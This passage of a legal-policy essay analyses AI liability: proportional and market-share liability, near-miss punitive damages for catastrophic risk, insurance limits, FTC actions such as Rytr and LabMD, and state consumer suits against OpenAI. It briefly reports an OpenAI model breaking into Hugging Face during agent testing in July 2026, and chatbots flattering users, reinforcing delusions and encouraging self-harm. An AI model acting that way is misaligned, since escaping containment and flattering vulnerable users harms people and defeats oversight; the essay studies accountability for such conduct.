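| 40 | 4.0 | 75% | $9 billion | $12 billion | $9 billion |

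Under the ordinary rule, a company has little reason to reduce a risk that is below double the normal rate, and it pays for more harm than it caused when the risk is above that level. Proportional liability gives the company the right incentive at every level of risk, but it compensates victims badly. At a relative risk of 1.2, five-sixths of the money goes to people who would have become ill anyway, and the 2,000 victims each bear $250,000 of their loss. That may still be better for them than bearing the whole loss.

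American courts already do something similar in medical cases. In *Matsuyama v. Birnbaum* (2008), a Massachusetts doctor failed to diagnose a man's stomach cancer while the man still had a 37.5% chance of survival. His family recovered 37.5% of the damages for his death. But courts have mostly limited this approach to medical negligence, where a patient had a relationship with a particular doctor. In *Ayers*, the Supreme Court of New Jersey suggested that the legislature could ease the burden of proof where an exposed population has significantly more disease than normal. A legislature could do the same for chatbots, but it would have to decide how strong the population evidence must be.

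### Market-share liability

*Sindell v. Abbott Laboratories* (1980), decided by California's highest court, is the best-known case in which plaintiffs could sue without proving which company had harmed them. Doctors had prescribed the drug DES to pregnant women, some of whose daughters developed cancer many years later. About 200 companies had made DES, and by then few daughters could find out which one had made the pills their mothers took. The court let a daughter sue companies that together had sold a substantial share of the drug. Each company would pay in proportion to its market share unless it proved that it had not made the pills her mother took.

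Lior (2024), in *Holding AI Accountable*, argues that this rule suits AI because a few large companies dominate the industry, their systems are similar, and some harms will appear only years later. She acknowledges that courts have been reluctant to apply it beyond DES, partly because it requires nearly interchangeable products. Chatbots are a poor fit because two models can behave very differently in the same situation, as Gray Swan's cheating rates show, and most users know which one they used.

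More importantly, *Sindell* helped DES daughters who knew that the drug had probably caused their illness but did not know who had made it. The person in the chatbot example has a different problem, because he knows who made the chatbot but cannot prove that it made him ill. Market shares would matter mainly if he had used several chatbots and could not tell which one had affected him. Even then, a court would have to combine the two methods, so a company with half the market would owe half of one-sixth of his loss, or $25,000 of the $300,000.

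### Evidence about chatbots

OpenAI published the best-known figures on mental health among chatbot users in October 2025, in *Strengthening ChatGPT's responses in sensitive conversations*. It estimated that 0.07% of weekly users showed possible signs of psychosis or mania, and that 0.15% had conversations containing explicit indicators of potential suicidal planning or intent. OpenAI reported 800 million weekly users at the time, so the second figure amounts to about 1.2 million people a week. OpenAI warned that such conversations were rare and hard to detect, and that its estimates might change as its methods improved.

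These are rates among users, and calculating a relative risk also requires the rate among similar people who did not use ChatGPT. If 0.05% of those non-users were planning suicide in a given week, the RR would be 3. If the figure was 0.15%, the RR would be 1 and there would be no sign of harm. If it was 0.3%, users would be less likely than non-users to be planning suicide. A US government survey found that about 1.4% of adults had made a suicide plan during 2023, but that figure isn't comparable because it covers a year instead of a week and relies on survey answers instead of a computer's classification of chats. Even a well-matched rate would not prove that ChatGPT caused any difference, since some people may turn to it because they are already suicidal.

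Psychiatric records avoid one of these problems, since clinicians have examined the patients. In research published in 2026, Søren Østergaard and colleagues at Aarhus University searched the records of about 54,000 psychiatric patients in Denmark and found 38 whose chatbot use may have harmed them. This is evidence that such harm can happen, but it does not give a relative risk, because clinicians do not routinely ask about chatbots and the researchers looked for reported harm rather than comparing users with non-users.

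Experiments can remove the difference between people who choose a chatbot and people who don't. Myra Cheng and colleagues (2025), in *Sycophantic AI Decreases Prosocial Intentions and Promotes Dependence*, ran two experiments with 1,604 people. In one, participants discussed a real conflict from their lives with a chatbot that either flattered them or did not. Those who talked to the flattering version became more convinced that they were right and less willing to repair the relationship. Because the versions were assigned at random, this is good evidence that flattery caused the change. But a court would hardly treat stubbornness after one conversation as an injury, and the result provides little evidence about psychosis.

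A trial that measured serious illness would need about 4.3 million people in each group for a year to have an 80% chance of detecting a rise from 10 to 12 cases per 100,000 at the usual level of statistical confidence. A university could not recruit that many, but a company that releases a new model to some users before others routinely creates groups of this size. The company would still need to know who became ill. Hospitals have that information but rarely know which model a patient was using.

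## Damages for near misses: a proposal to price catastrophic risk

The law professor Gabriel Weil wants AI developers to pay for disasters that have not happened, unlike proportional liability, which makes a company pay for its share of existing illnesses. *Closing the AI Accountability Gap*, his article due to appear in 2027, starts from the problem that victims of a catastrophe may be unable to collect ordinary damages. A large disaster could bankrupt the developer, and a worse one could leave no courts or anyone to sue.

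Weil proposes collecting damages for catastrophic risk before a catastrophe happens. If a developer's conduct causes a fairly small accident but could also have caused a catastrophe, the victim would receive ordinary damages plus punitive damages that reflect the larger risk. Courts normally award punitive damages to punish outrageous behaviour, but Weil would use them to charge developers for the risk they created.

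Weil would count an accident only if the most cost-effective precautions against it would also have made the catastrophe less likely. The July 2026 break-in by an OpenAI model might well qualify, because better containment helps prevent both minor and major escapes. A chatbot's false claim that a job applicant is a thief probably would not qualify.

### The arithmetic

If a developer skips some safety tests and this creates a 1 in 1,000 chance of a $1 trillion disaster, the expected loss (the cost multiplied by its probability) is $1 billion. The same conduct can cause smaller accidents that each do $20 million of damage. To make the developer pay $1 billion on average, courts would spread that sum over the smaller accidents they expect such conduct to cause.

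| Smaller accidents expected | Punitive damages for each | Multiple of the $20 million harm |
|---|---|---|
| 10 | $100 million | 5 |
| 1 | $1 billion | 50 |
| 0.1 (a 1 in 10 chance of one) | $10 billion | 500 |
| 0.005 (a 1 in 200 chance of one) | $200 billion | 10,000 |

The rule works best when small accidents are common. In the last row, a court would have to award $200 billion over a $20 million accident, which could bankrupt the developer and bring back the original problem.

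These damages strongly affect the choices of a developer that can pay them. In Ramakrishnan's example of a $5 billion developer and a $200 billion catastrophe, strict liability alone made the basic safety programme the cheapest choice. If courts also charged the developer, through smaller accidents, for the $195 billion it could never pay after a catastrophe, the basic programme would cost it $2,010 million and the comprehensive one $400 million, the same as their cost to society. It would then choose the comprehensive programme, as long as courts estimated the odds correctly.

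### Strict liability

Weil would also make developers strictly liable for the harm their models cause, so victims would not have to prove carelessness. American courts apply strict liability to a few abnormally dangerous activities, such as keeping wild animals or storing explosives in a populated area. According to *Tort Law and Frontier AI Governance* (van der Merwe, Ramakrishnan and Anderljung, 2024), courts consider how large the risk is, how far care can reduce it, how valuable the activity is and how common it is. The last factor helps Weil's case, because few companies build frontier models. But courts rarely add activities to this category, and they usually do not apply strict liability to a dangerous object after its maker has sold it.

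Economists often defend strict liability because it affects how much of a risky activity people do, as well as how carefully they do it. Ramakrishnan gives the example of a truck driver who takes a long route to the grocery store because it is prettier. He puts more pedestrians at risk, but hardly any judge would let a jury find that choice negligent. Under strict liability, he would have to weigh the prettier drive against the accidents he might pay for.

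Weil argues that negligence law has the same gap with frontier AI, because if a model develops a dangerous behaviour that nobody could have predicted or prevented, a court cannot name a precaution the developer should have taken. Ramakrishnan replies that releasing such a model can itself be careless, and that a jury is unlikely to accept unpredictability as an excuse. He found no case in which a developer had tried that defence. Developers have argued instead that they took reasonable precautions.

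He is probably right about a chatbot that urges a child to kill himself. A jury's verdict is harder to predict when a developer followed industry best practice and still had an accident, and strict liability would remove that uncertainty.

Ramakrishnan also thinks negligence gives a company's lawyers more influence. They can tell executives that thorough testing might save the company from ruin, whereas under ordinary strict liability the company would owe damages even if it had tested thoroughly. Weil's punitive damages would largely restore the lawyers' argument, because a developer that had reduced the chance of catastrophe would pay less after each small accident. A legislature could also adopt the punitive damages without strict liability, so that only careless developers paid them.

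A Rhode Island bill, S0358, came close to strict liability. As AI Frontiers' *We're Not Ready for AI Liability* (2025) describes it, the bill would let injured people who were not users sue a developer if its model did something that would count as negligent or intentional wrongdoing by a human. The developer could be liable even if it had been very careful. But the bill would not make the developer pay for a catastrophe that had not occurred.

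### When regulation works better

In *Liability for Harm versus Regulation of Safety* (1984), the economist Steven Shavell compared making companies pay for accidents with making them follow safety rules. Liability has an advantage when companies understand their risks better than a regulator does. It also tends to be cheaper to run, because courts act only after someone has been harmed.

Regulation has the advantage over liability when a company could not pay for all the harm it might do, or when it might never face a lawsuit. Shavell wrote that a company might escape suit because the harm is spread so thinly that no victim finds it worth suing, because it takes years to appear, or because nobody can trace it to the company. He had pollution in mind, but the same reasons apply to scattered and statistical harms from AI.

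Developers know more about their models than any regulator, which favours liability, but the risk of bankruptcy and the difficulty of tracing harm favour regulation. Shavell thought that society often needs both. Van der Merwe and colleagues reach a similar view. They would choose regulation if forced to pick one, and would use tort law to fill the gap until regulation arrives and to supplement it afterwards. They add that judges sometimes limit a company's liability because the sums are enormous.

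Weil tries to solve the bankruptcy problem without a regulator. His proposal helps much less with untraceable harm, because every award still requires a victim to show that the model caused an accident.

### The limits of insurance

Insurance could, in principle, pay victims when the developer cannot, but Anthropic has warned investors that insurance might not be enough. Four nonprofits quote the warning in a November 2026 suit against leading AI companies, Irreplaceable Education Fund's *Complaint for Injunctive Relief for Violations of the Unfair Competition Law*. They cite page 53 of the 10 November version of Anthropic's share-offering document, and summarize it as saying that a catastrophic AI accident could cause more harm than all insurers together could cover.

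The warning was already in Anthropic's *Form S-1 Registration Statement* (2026), which the company filed on 26 October. According to EconoTimes' *Anthropic IPO Filing Warns Catastrophic AI Losses Could Exceed Insurance Capacity* (2026), that version said that one insurer, or even the whole industry, might lack the capacity or expertise to cover the harm. The nonprofits' summary leaves out expertise, which matters a little because insurers can learn to price an unfamiliar risk, but learning would not give them another trillion dollars to pay claims.

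The statement is also weaker evidence than an insurer's own estimate would be. Companies selling shares list risks partly to protect themselves from investor lawsuits, and Anthropic's filing spends 90 of its roughly 300 pages on them (ABC News, *Anthropic's SEC filing devotes 90 pages to risk*, 2026). But Sellers (2026) reports in *Anthropic’s IPO filing admits a worst-case AI disaster could be too big* that insurance did not fully pay for a much smaller loss, the company's $1.5 billion copyright settlement.

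Without enough insurance, victims would depend on the developer's own assets. Mowshowitz (2026), in *Anthropic Files Its S-1*, puts Anthropic's funds at $131 billion before the share sale, which would cover about 13% of a $1 trillion loss. He also estimates that the company has committed roughly $800 billion to computing power, so its suppliers might compete with victims for what remained. A developer's shares can be worth far more than its cash, and fear of losing that value gives it a reason to be careful. But a catastrophe would probably destroy much of that value before victims could collect it.

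### Constitutional limits on punitive damages

The US Constitution's guarantee of due process limits how much a court can award to punish a defendant. In *State Farm v. Campbell* (2003), an insurance company had refused to settle claims over a fatal car crash, exposing its customer to a judgment far above his policy limit. The customer and his wife won $1 million in compensation and $145 million in punitive damages. The US Supreme Court overturned the punitive award. It set no fixed maximum, but wrote that few punitive awards well above a single-digit multiple of the compensation would be constitutional, and that when the compensation is substantial, the limit might be an amount equal to it.

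In the example above, $100 million is a single-digit multiple of the $20 million in compensation, but $20 million is substantial compensation, so a court might allow only another $20 million. The $1 billion award, at fifty times the compensation, would almost certainly fail unless an exception applied.

The court left room for higher multiples when a very bad act causes only a small financial loss, or when a wrong is hard to detect. A few months later, in *Mathias v. Accor Economy Lodging* (2003), a federal appeals court upheld punitive damages of about 37 times the compensation. Bedbugs had bitten two guests at a motel whose managers knew about the infestation. Each guest received $5,000 in compensation and $186,000 in punitive damages. Judge Richard Posner reasoned that the motel might otherwise profit from the many guests who never sued. That reasoning could help a user who proves that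 a developer knowingly let its model cheat people out of small sums, but it is less useful to a company that has lost $20 million and so already has a strong reason to sue.

Weil's best precedent is *TXO Production v. Alliance Resources* (1993), a dispute over oil and gas rights. The Supreme Court upheld $10 million in punitive damages on top of $19,000 in compensation, and the main opinion considered the harm the defendant's scheme could have done if it had succeeded. It repeated a state court's example of a man who fires a gun into a crowd and hits only a $10 pair of glasses. A jury could make him pay thousands, because he might have killed someone.

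But *Philip Morris v. Williams* (2007) makes this precedent hard to apply to catastrophic risk. The widow of an Oregon smoker won about $821,000 in compensation and $79.5 million in punitive damages, after her lawyer asked the jury to think of other smokers in the state. The Supreme Court held, 5–4, that a jury may not punish a defendant for injuring people outside the case. It also said that "potential harm" in cases such as *TXO* meant potential harm to the plaintiff. If a $1 trillion loss fell evenly on 330 million Americans, one plaintiff's share would be about $3,000, which adds almost nothing to a $20 million claim.

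A jury may still consider the danger to others when deciding how blameworthy the defendant was, which could justify a high award within the usual range. But Weil's formula makes the defendant pay directly for the danger to strangers, which *Philip Morris* seems to forbid. The tobacco company eventually lost, because Oregon's highest court upheld the same award on a point of state procedure and the Supreme Court let that decision stand.

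State law is another obstacle because punitive damages generally require malice or recklessness. Weil also knows of no precedent for basing them on a disaster that did not occur, so he expects legislatures would have to change the rules. A statute could remove the need to prove recklessness, but it could not override *Philip Morris*. A legislature might do better to have the state collect the money as a civil penalty. The state acts for the public, so the objection to punishing a defendant for harm to strangers would be much weaker, although the Constitution also forbids excessive fines.

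### Estimating the odds

Even a lawful award would depend on a probability that nobody can measure well. If ten smaller accidents were expected, a 1 in 100 chance of catastrophe would produce punitive damages of $1 billion for each accident, while a 1 in 10,000 chance would produce $10 million. Each side could find experts to defend its figure, and neither would be proved wrong if the catastrophe didn't happen. AI Frontiers raises the concern that judges without technical expertise could shape AI development in ways they did not intend, and the same concern applies to juries.

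Juries already weigh uncertain dangers in negligence cases, but they only have to decide whether a risk was too large to justify. Weil's formula requires a numerical estimate of the risk, and developers' public statements are a poor source for one. The nonprofits cite Dario Amodei, Anthropic's chief executive, as putting the chance that AI's future goes "really, really badly" at about 25%. That figure covers the whole industry and doesn't measure how much danger one company added by skipping a test.

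The US government already has insurers estimate the cost of hypothetical terrorist attacks, such as a bomb in a shipping container that wrecks a port, and *We Don't Need to Wait for an AI Disaster* (Carpenter, 2026) proposes the same exercise for AI. This would give courts better evidence about the size of a loss, the $1 trillion in the example, but its probability, the 1 in 1,000, would remain a matter of judgment. A legislature could instead fix a sum for each type of accident, which would make awards more predictable but less accurate.

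The formula would also make a developer's own risk estimates valuable to plaintiffs. A company that calculated a 1 in 1,000 chance of disaster would be giving them their best evidence. Ramakrishnan worries that developers have an incentive not to investigate risks, and Weil's rule could strengthen it. Courts could counter this by assuming a higher risk when a developer had failed to test, but they would then need a standard for adequate testing.

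### Useful work and private certification

Another objection is that heavy liability would stop developers from releasing useful models. Suppose a model would bring society $3 billion in benefits, of which the developer would earn $500 million, and would create $1 billion in expected harm. Society would gain from its release, but a developer that had to pay for all the harm would not release it. Ramakrishnan prefers negligence partly because a jury can consider benefits to other people. He points out that a model that can find security flaws helps defenders as well as attackers.

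A supporter of Weil could answer that the developer in this example can still lower its bill by making the model safer. The government could also subsidise models with large public benefits, although it would have to decide which ones deserved the money.

In *A Framework for the Private Governance of Frontier Artificial Intelligence*, the policy researcher Dean Ball (2025) argues against using tort law to make developers bear the costs they impose on others, though he accepts that they should bear some of those costs. He imagines AI agents committing 10,000 frauds in a day, and thinks it would be unjust to leave the police and taxpayers to deal with each one while the developer did nothing.

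Under Ball's alternative, the government would license and supervise several competing private bodies, which would check whether developers meet a high standard of care. Developers could choose whether to take part, and those that did would be protected from tort claims over users' misuse of their models. Ball expects the private bodies to be better funded than a government agency and to adopt new technology faster.

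A great advantage of the plan is that it applies before anyone is hurt. But if a certified model helped a terrorist make a pathogen, the victims could not sue the developer for the misuse, even if the certifier had missed an obvious danger. The protection would not cover an accident like the July 2026 break-in, because no user told the model to attack anyone, so Weil's rule could still apply. The rule might also encourage developers to seek certification, since protection from lawsuits is worth more when lawsuits are expensive.

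### Waiting for the first accident

Courts could award near-miss damages only after a near miss, and Weil accepts that his rule would not work well against dangers that give little warning. A model that can help make a pathogen might cause no small accidents before someone used it in an attack. Developers might also learn to prevent the small accidents that lead to lawsuits without making a catastrophe less likely. Weil would try to prevent this by reducing punitive damages when the risk of small accidents is only loosely connected to the risk of catastrophe, but that would also reduce damages for the dangers that give the least warning.

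For these cases he suggests compulsory insurance, with more cover required for more dangerous models. A developer would have to persuade an insurer that its plans were safe enough before training or releasing a model. But if Anthropic is right about the industry's capacity, no insurer may be able to offer full cover. *The Insurance Industry’s Retreat from AI Threatens to Slow Innovation and Adoption*, from the Washington think tank CSIS, observes that for many businesses, activities they cannot insure are effectively prohibited. A legislature could avoid an accidental ban by requiring less cover, but the largest losses would then remain uninsured.

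*Bootstrapping Frontier AI Governance by Mutualizing Risk* (Dattani, 2026) proposes a mutual insurer for frontier AI companies. With the members' own money at stake, the insurer would enforce safety standards and have members review one another's incidents. This could improve safety before the first serious accident, and the members would have expertise that ordinary insurers may lack. But the insurer could not cover a $1 trillion loss unless its members, or the government backing them, could raise that much.

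## Rytr and the state suits against OpenAI: consumer protection without an injured customer

Weil's near-miss damages depend on an accident with a victim who sues. A consumer protection agency often needs neither. Iowa's Consumer Fraud Act, for example, forbids deception in selling or advertising "whether or not a person has in fact been misled, deceived, or damaged". A company breaks this law by making a misleading claim, even if nobody buys anything.

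The government can sue without an injured customer because it is enforcing a rule, whereas a private plaintiff seeks a remedy for her own loss. In Justice Kavanaugh's *TransUnion* example, the federal government could sue the polluting factory, but the woman in Hawaii could not. State attorneys general have a similar role under state law and usually sue in state courts, where Article III does not apply.

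### Deception and unfairness

Section 5 of the Federal Trade Commission Act forbids "unfair or deceptive acts or practices" in commerce. Congress added those words in 1938. In 1931, the Supreme Court had thrown out an FTC order against the seller of a quack slimming remedy because the commission had not shown that the seller's competitors had lost business. Only the government can enforce section 5, so a misled customer cannot sue under it.

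Under the FTC's 1983 policy statement, a claim or omission is deceptive if it is likely to mislead consumers acting reasonably and is material, meaning likely to affect their choices. The commission need not prove that the company meant to deceive or that anyone believed the claim. A company must also have a reasonable basis for a factual claim at the time it makes the claim. The FTC used this rule against DoNotPay, which advertised a "robot lawyer" but, according to the commission, had never tested whether its output was as good as a human lawyer's. DoNotPay agreed to pay $193,000, and the FTC did not need to find a customer who had lost a case.

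Deception law can therefore reach a latent risk. If a developer announces that it has tested a model for dangerous biological knowledge when it has not, the claim is false even if the model turns out to be harmless.

A practice is unfair if it causes or "is likely to cause" substantial injury that consumers cannot reasonably avoid and that is not outweighed by benefits to consumers or competition. Under the FTC's 1980 policy statement, "a small harm to a large number of people" can count as substantial. In *Orkin Exterminating v. FTC* (1988), a federal appeals court upheld the FTC's finding that a pest control company had acted unfairly by raising annual fees it had promised to keep fixed. The increase was typically $25 or more for each of over 200,000 customers. The ten million overcharged shoppers would be in much the same position, and the FTC could add their losses together.

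Milder effects are harder to reach. The 1980 statement says that emotional impact will not ordinarily make a practice unfair, so the FTC would have to show that a chatbot's flattery cost users money or damaged their health.

The ban on unfair practices is better suited to statistical harm than tort law is. In the earlier example, where a chatbot causes 2,000 of 12,000 psychiatric cases, the FTC would have to prove that the chatbot caused the extra cases, but would not have to identify the people affected. The developer would reply that the chatbot benefits millions of other people. But the FTC could challenge a narrower practice with far smaller benefits, such as training the chatbot to agree with users so readily that it confirms delusions.

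The FTC's remedies are fairly weak. It can order a company to stop, but it generally cannot fine it for a first breach of section 5. A company that later violates the order can face a penalty of more than $50,000 per violation. In *AMG Capital Management v. FTC* (2021), the Supreme Court also ended the commission's usual way of recovering consumers' money in court.

### A tool for writing fake reviews

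In September 2024 the FTC brought deception and unfairness charges against Rytr, which sold an AI writing service. One of its tools turned a few words from a subscriber into a detailed customer review, often with particulars the subscriber had not supplied. Hogan Lovells' *In rare move, FTC sets aside Rytr order for burdening AI innovation* reports the FTC's allegation that some subscribers had generated tens of thousands of reviews.

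The FTC charged Rytr with giving its customers the means to deceive the public. It also called Rytr's review generator unfair because the tool could produce large numbers of reviews without regard for accuracy and had little or no legitimate use. Rytr settled, and a December 2024 consent order banned it from offering any service for generating reviews.

The FTC's complaint against Rytr did not allege that anyone had published any of the reviews its tool generated. This made the case a good test of whether the FTC can act against a latent capability. The tool could write deceptive reviews, and the commission inferred from the number generated that people were using it to deceive.

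Two commissioners, Andrew Ferguson and Melissa Holyoak, dissented. Ferguson argued that the same theory would also apply to the makers of pencils, typewriters and billboards, since somebody could use any of them for a false advertisement. He became chairman in January 2025, and the commission set aside the Rytr order that December with the company's consent.

The FTC's *Order Reopening and Setting Aside Order* says a supplier may be responsible for a customer's deception if it wrote the deceptive material itself, if its product is inherently deceptive, or if it knows or has reason to know that the customer will use the product to break the law. The commission found that none of the three applied to Rytr. The tool could help an honest customer draft a review, and the complaint had not connected the large volumes of reviews to any knowledge of fraud on Rytr's part. The unfairness charge failed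 because the complaint had not shown that injury was likely or that it would outweigh the tool's benefits.

Ferguson's comparison is unconvincing, because a pencil does not invent a customer's experience with a product. His objection about evidence is stronger. A person who orders thousands of reviews in a month is probably not describing their own purchases, but the FTC could have looked for those reviews online. In *FTC v. Neovi* (2010), the FTC had better evidence against a website that let people create cheques without properly verifying that they controlled the bank accounts. The site had honest users, but fraudsters also used it to take money from strangers, and the company knew this. A federal appeals court held the company liable for an unfair practice.

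The FTC, not a court, reversed the Rytr order, so a future commission could return to the 2024 view. The reversal was also partly political. President Trump's AI Action Plan had told the FTC to review orders that unduly burdened AI innovation, and the reversal was the commission's first action under the plan, according to Inside Privacy's *FTC Sets Aside Rytr Final Order*.

For now, though, the decision makes federal action against a latent capability unlikely. Parker Poe's *FTC Reopens and Vacates Prior Order Against AI Writing Tool Provider* (2025) interprets it as an attempt to rule out cases based mainly on speculative misuse by customers. A model that can help someone make a pathogen also helps honest biologists, and before the first attack there may be no particular misuser for its developer to know about. The commission said it would still pursue companies that deceive consumers about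 what their AI can do, and cited DoNotPay as an example.

### LabMD and the meaning of "likely"

The FTC had an earlier dispute with LabMD, a cancer-testing laboratory in Atlanta, over likely injury. An employee had installed a music-sharing program on a work computer, which exposed a file containing personal details of about 9,300 patients. A security company found the file in 2008 and tried to sell LabMD its services. After LabMD refused, the company gave the information to the FTC, which charged the laboratory with unfairly lax data security.

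The FTC's own administrative judge dismissed the case in 2015. There was no evidence that any patient had suffered identity theft in the seven years since the discovery, and he held that "likely" meant probable, not just possible. The commissioners overruled him in 2016, reasoning that a practice could be likely to cause substantial injury if the potential injury was very large, even if its probability was low.

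That interpretation would be very useful against catastrophic risk. The 2016 commissioners might have considered a 1 in 1,000 chance of a $1 trillion disaster enough. But the Eleventh Circuit suspended their order later that year and doubted that "likely" could include something with a low likelihood.

The final decision, *LabMD v. FTC* (2018), left open whether a very grave danger can make up for a low probability of harm. The judges assumed that LabMD's conduct had been unfair and struck down the FTC's order because it was too vague. Another appeals court had already observed in *FTC v. Wyndham Worldwide* (2015) that a practice can be unfair before it has injured anyone, so the FTC can act early. Courts have not settled how to weigh grave but unlikely harms in the law of standing either.

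The FTC had ordered LabMD to set up a "reasonably designed" security programme. Judge Gerald Tjoflat imagined the FTC later accusing LabMD of disobeying the order. The FTC's expert would testify that a reasonable programme includes a certain safeguard, and LabMD's expert would disagree. Since the order never mentioned the safeguard, a judge could not fairly punish LabMD for leaving it out.

An order to make a chatbot "reasonably safe" would have the same problem. The FTC could avoid that problem by ordering a developer to run a specific sycophancy test before each release and to hold back any model whose rate of sycophantic answers exceeded a set limit. But the commission would have to know which test to choose and what rate is acceptable, so this would work only for tendencies that someone has already learned to measure.

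### Florida's suit

States have their own consumer protection laws, and many allow penalties for a first offence. On 1 June 2026, Florida became the first state to sue OpenAI. The Florida Attorney General's *Complaint* (2026) also names Sam Altman, OpenAI's chief executive. Four of its ten counts rely on the Florida Deceptive and Unfair Trade Practices Act, and the others include negligence, defective design and public nuisance. The state disclaims any federal claim, which should help keep the case in state court.

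Florida says OpenAI misled the public with claims that "ChatGPT helps keep teens safe by default" and that safety is core to its mission. It also objects to Altman's description of GPT-5 as a "team of Ph.D. level experts in your pocket". The state alleges that ChatGPT is unreliable, gives dangerous advice, encourages self-harm and makes some teenagers addicted, and that OpenAI rushed its safety testing.

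Evidence of how a model tends to behave is easier to use in this kind of case. A family suing over a suicide must connect the model's general behaviour to one death. On its deception count, Florida mainly has to show that OpenAI's claims were misleading about how ChatGPT behaves, so a high rate of bad answers can be direct proof. The state cites a study in which AI assistants misrepresented the news in about 45% of their answers, but the study covered several companies' assistants, and a figure for ChatGPT alone would be better evidence.

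The difference also affects how much the timing of the sycophancy update matters. Florida describes the GPT-4o that Adam Raine used as the same model OpenAI later admitted was "overly supportive but disingenuous". But OpenAI made that admission about an update released two weeks after Adam died. That timing could be a serious problem in his parents' case, but Florida could still argue that OpenAI misled the public while the update was live.

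Florida even treats part of the model's disposition as deceptive, arguing that ChatGPT's use of "I" and its emotional language falsely suggest that it has human characteristics. If a court agreed, the way the model talks could count as a misleading claim even if the advertising was honest. The state cites an experiment in which people mistook an OpenAI model for a human more often than they correctly identified the human. But those participants did not know which of their two chat partners was the machine, whereas anyone who opens ChatGPT knows it is software. Florida would have a stronger argument if it had evidence that children or deluded users come to believe that ChatGPT cares about them.

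Florida may still have to show some harm. The definition of deception the state quotes requires a claim likely to mislead a reasonable consumer "to the consumer's detriment", and OpenAI could argue that a user who got good answers suffered no detriment. The state's traditional definition of unfairness is looser, because it covers practices that offend public policy and are immoral or unethical, as well as those that substantially injure consumers.

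### The eight suits of October 2026

On 14 October 2026 Arizona, Arkansas, Idaho, Iowa, Kansas, Montana, Nebraska and West Virginia sued OpenAI in their own state courts. Bernard and Hendrix found long identical passages in the complaints, which the same outside lawyers helped prepare. Iowa's attorney general, Brenna Bird, said that suing separately let each state use its own law, and that Iowa's law allowed her to act for "the whole group of Iowans who have been hurt" (Opsahl, *Kansas AG moves to sue OpenAI over safety of ChatGPT*, 2026).

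The states allege that OpenAI created a false appearance of safety. According to Bernard and Hendrix, the states' examples include OpenAI's largely abandoned nonprofit status, its unfulfilled pledge to spend more of its computing power on safety research, and the app's age ratings of 12+ and 13+. The pledge may be especially useful to the states because it can be checked against the company's records. But a judge could dismiss a statement such as "safety is core to our mission" as puffery, a vague boast that no reasonable customer relies on.

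The complaints also describe ChatGPT's dispositions. The states say OpenAI made ChatGPT agreeable and apparently compassionate so that people would trust it and keep using it, and that ChatGPT then reinforced delusions, gave dangerous medical advice and helped users plan violence. *OpenAI faces suits for harming kids in Iowa, Kansas, Nebraska, West Virginia* (Carolino, 2026) lists the laws behind four of the suits. Most are general consumer protection statutes, but Nebraska also relies on its Age-Appropriate Online Design Code Act.

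Iowa has a separate count over OpenAI's testing of autonomous agents, which are AI systems that carry out tasks with little supervision. The count follows the July 2026 break-in at Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models. In August, a group of attorneys general, including Iowa's, wrote in the *MultiState Letter to OpenAI re Hugging Face* (2026) that OpenAI might have violated consumer protection law. They asked the company to stop all tests that had led to the break-in until it could show that it could run them safely.

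This count comes closest to treating a dangerous capability as a consumer protection violation, but it may be hard to win. Iowa's Consumer Fraud Act covers conduct connected with selling or advertising, and an internal test is neither. The act also defines an unfair practice as one that "causes" substantial injury to consumers, and omits the phrase "or is likely to cause" found in the federal definition. Iowa could argue that the tests made OpenAI's safety advertising false, but the case would again depend on what the company had told the public.

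### Meta as a model

The states are following a strategy that has already worked against Meta. Platformer's *Eight States Sue OpenAI, Alleging ChatGPT Harms Teens* (2026) describes a New Mexico case in which the state argued that Meta had told the public its platforms were safe for children when it knew they were not. A jury imposed $375 million in civil penalties, and in August 2026 a judge ordered another $567 million in relief.

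The same month, Meta agreed to a settlement worth up to $18 billion with nearly every state, ending a trial over teenage addiction to social media and requiring stronger protections for children on Facebook and Instagram (AsiaOne, *States sue AI giant OpenAI, saying its popular chatbot is hurting children*, 2026). The settlement shows that states can obtain changes to a product's design without each child having to prove an injury. But it sets no precedent for OpenAI, and the states had more bargaining power against Meta. Platformer counts 42 attorneys general in the 2023 Meta litigation, compared with eight in the October suits.

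### OpenAI's answer

OpenAI says it has "industry-leading" protections for different age groups and that no system can be perfect. In August 2026 it introduced ChatGPT for Teens, which has stricter safeguards and parental controls. It also says that teenagers spend less than 15 minutes a day on ChatGPT on average, and that nearly nine in ten teenage users use it for learning, information or practical tasks. But an average is a poor measure of use by the heaviest users, who may be at greatest risk.

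AsiaOne notes that all the incidents in the complaints may predate August. New safeguards could make a judge less willing to order further changes, though they would not remove penalties for earlier claims. The states doubt that the new version is any safer, and the watchdog group Common Sense Media found that some of its protections did not work as intended.

Platformer expects OpenAI to argue that ChatGPT's output is protected speech and that the people who came to harm were already in crisis. Both arguments are stronger against a grieving family than against a state. The First Amendment does not protect misleading advertising, so a state can challenge OpenAI's own claims without asking a court to punish anything ChatGPT wrote. A user's earlier illness also matters less in deciding whether OpenAI told the truth. Neither Florida's suit nor any of the eight October suits has gone to trial.

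### How penalties add up

Florida's law allows a penalty of up to $10,000 for each wilful violation, and a violation is wilful if the company knew or should have known that its conduct was unfair or deceptive. The total depends heavily on what counts as one violation. Florida says ChatGPT has "millions" of users in the state, including "tens of thousands" under 13. Taking the lowest figures those words allow, and assuming that OpenAI made 50 misleading safety claims, the maximum penalties would be:

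| What counts as one violation | Violations | Maximum penalty |
|---|---|---|
| Each misleading claim | 50 | $500,000 |
| Each user under 13 | 20,000 | $200 million |
| Each user in Florida | 2 million | $20 billion |

Counting young users would fit Florida's claim that OpenAI collected children's data without parental consent. Florida would have to prove that OpenAI knew these users were under 13 or had aimed the service at children, but not that the data collection hurt them.

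Iowa allows a higher penalty, up to $40,000 per violation, but under its statute a company does not commit additional violations merely by repeating conduct to more than one person. The same 50 claims would therefore cost OpenAI at most $2 million there, however many people saw them.

Courts have accepted very large counts of violations in other cases. New Mexico's maximum is $5,000 per violation, so the $375 million penalty against Meta implies at least 75,000 violations. In *People v. Johnson & Johnson* (2022), a California appeals court upheld $302 million in penalties for misleading marketing of pelvic implants, at $1,250 for each communication. The state did not have to prove that any particular patient had relied on these communications.

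Judges can set penalties well below the maximum, and a $20 billion award would face a challenge under the constitutional ban on excessive fines. Per-violation penalties still avoid a major difficulty in Weil's proposal, because a court can count users or advertisements without estimating the probability of a catastrophe. But the total may have little to do with the danger. A false claim about a harmless feature could bring a larger penalty than one about biological weapons if more people saw it.

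### The orders the states want

The states also want courts to change how OpenAI operates. Florida seeks an order requiring the company to get parental consent before collecting data from children under 13, and to follow specific steps for giving notice and letting parents review the information. A judge could easily tell whether OpenAI had complied.

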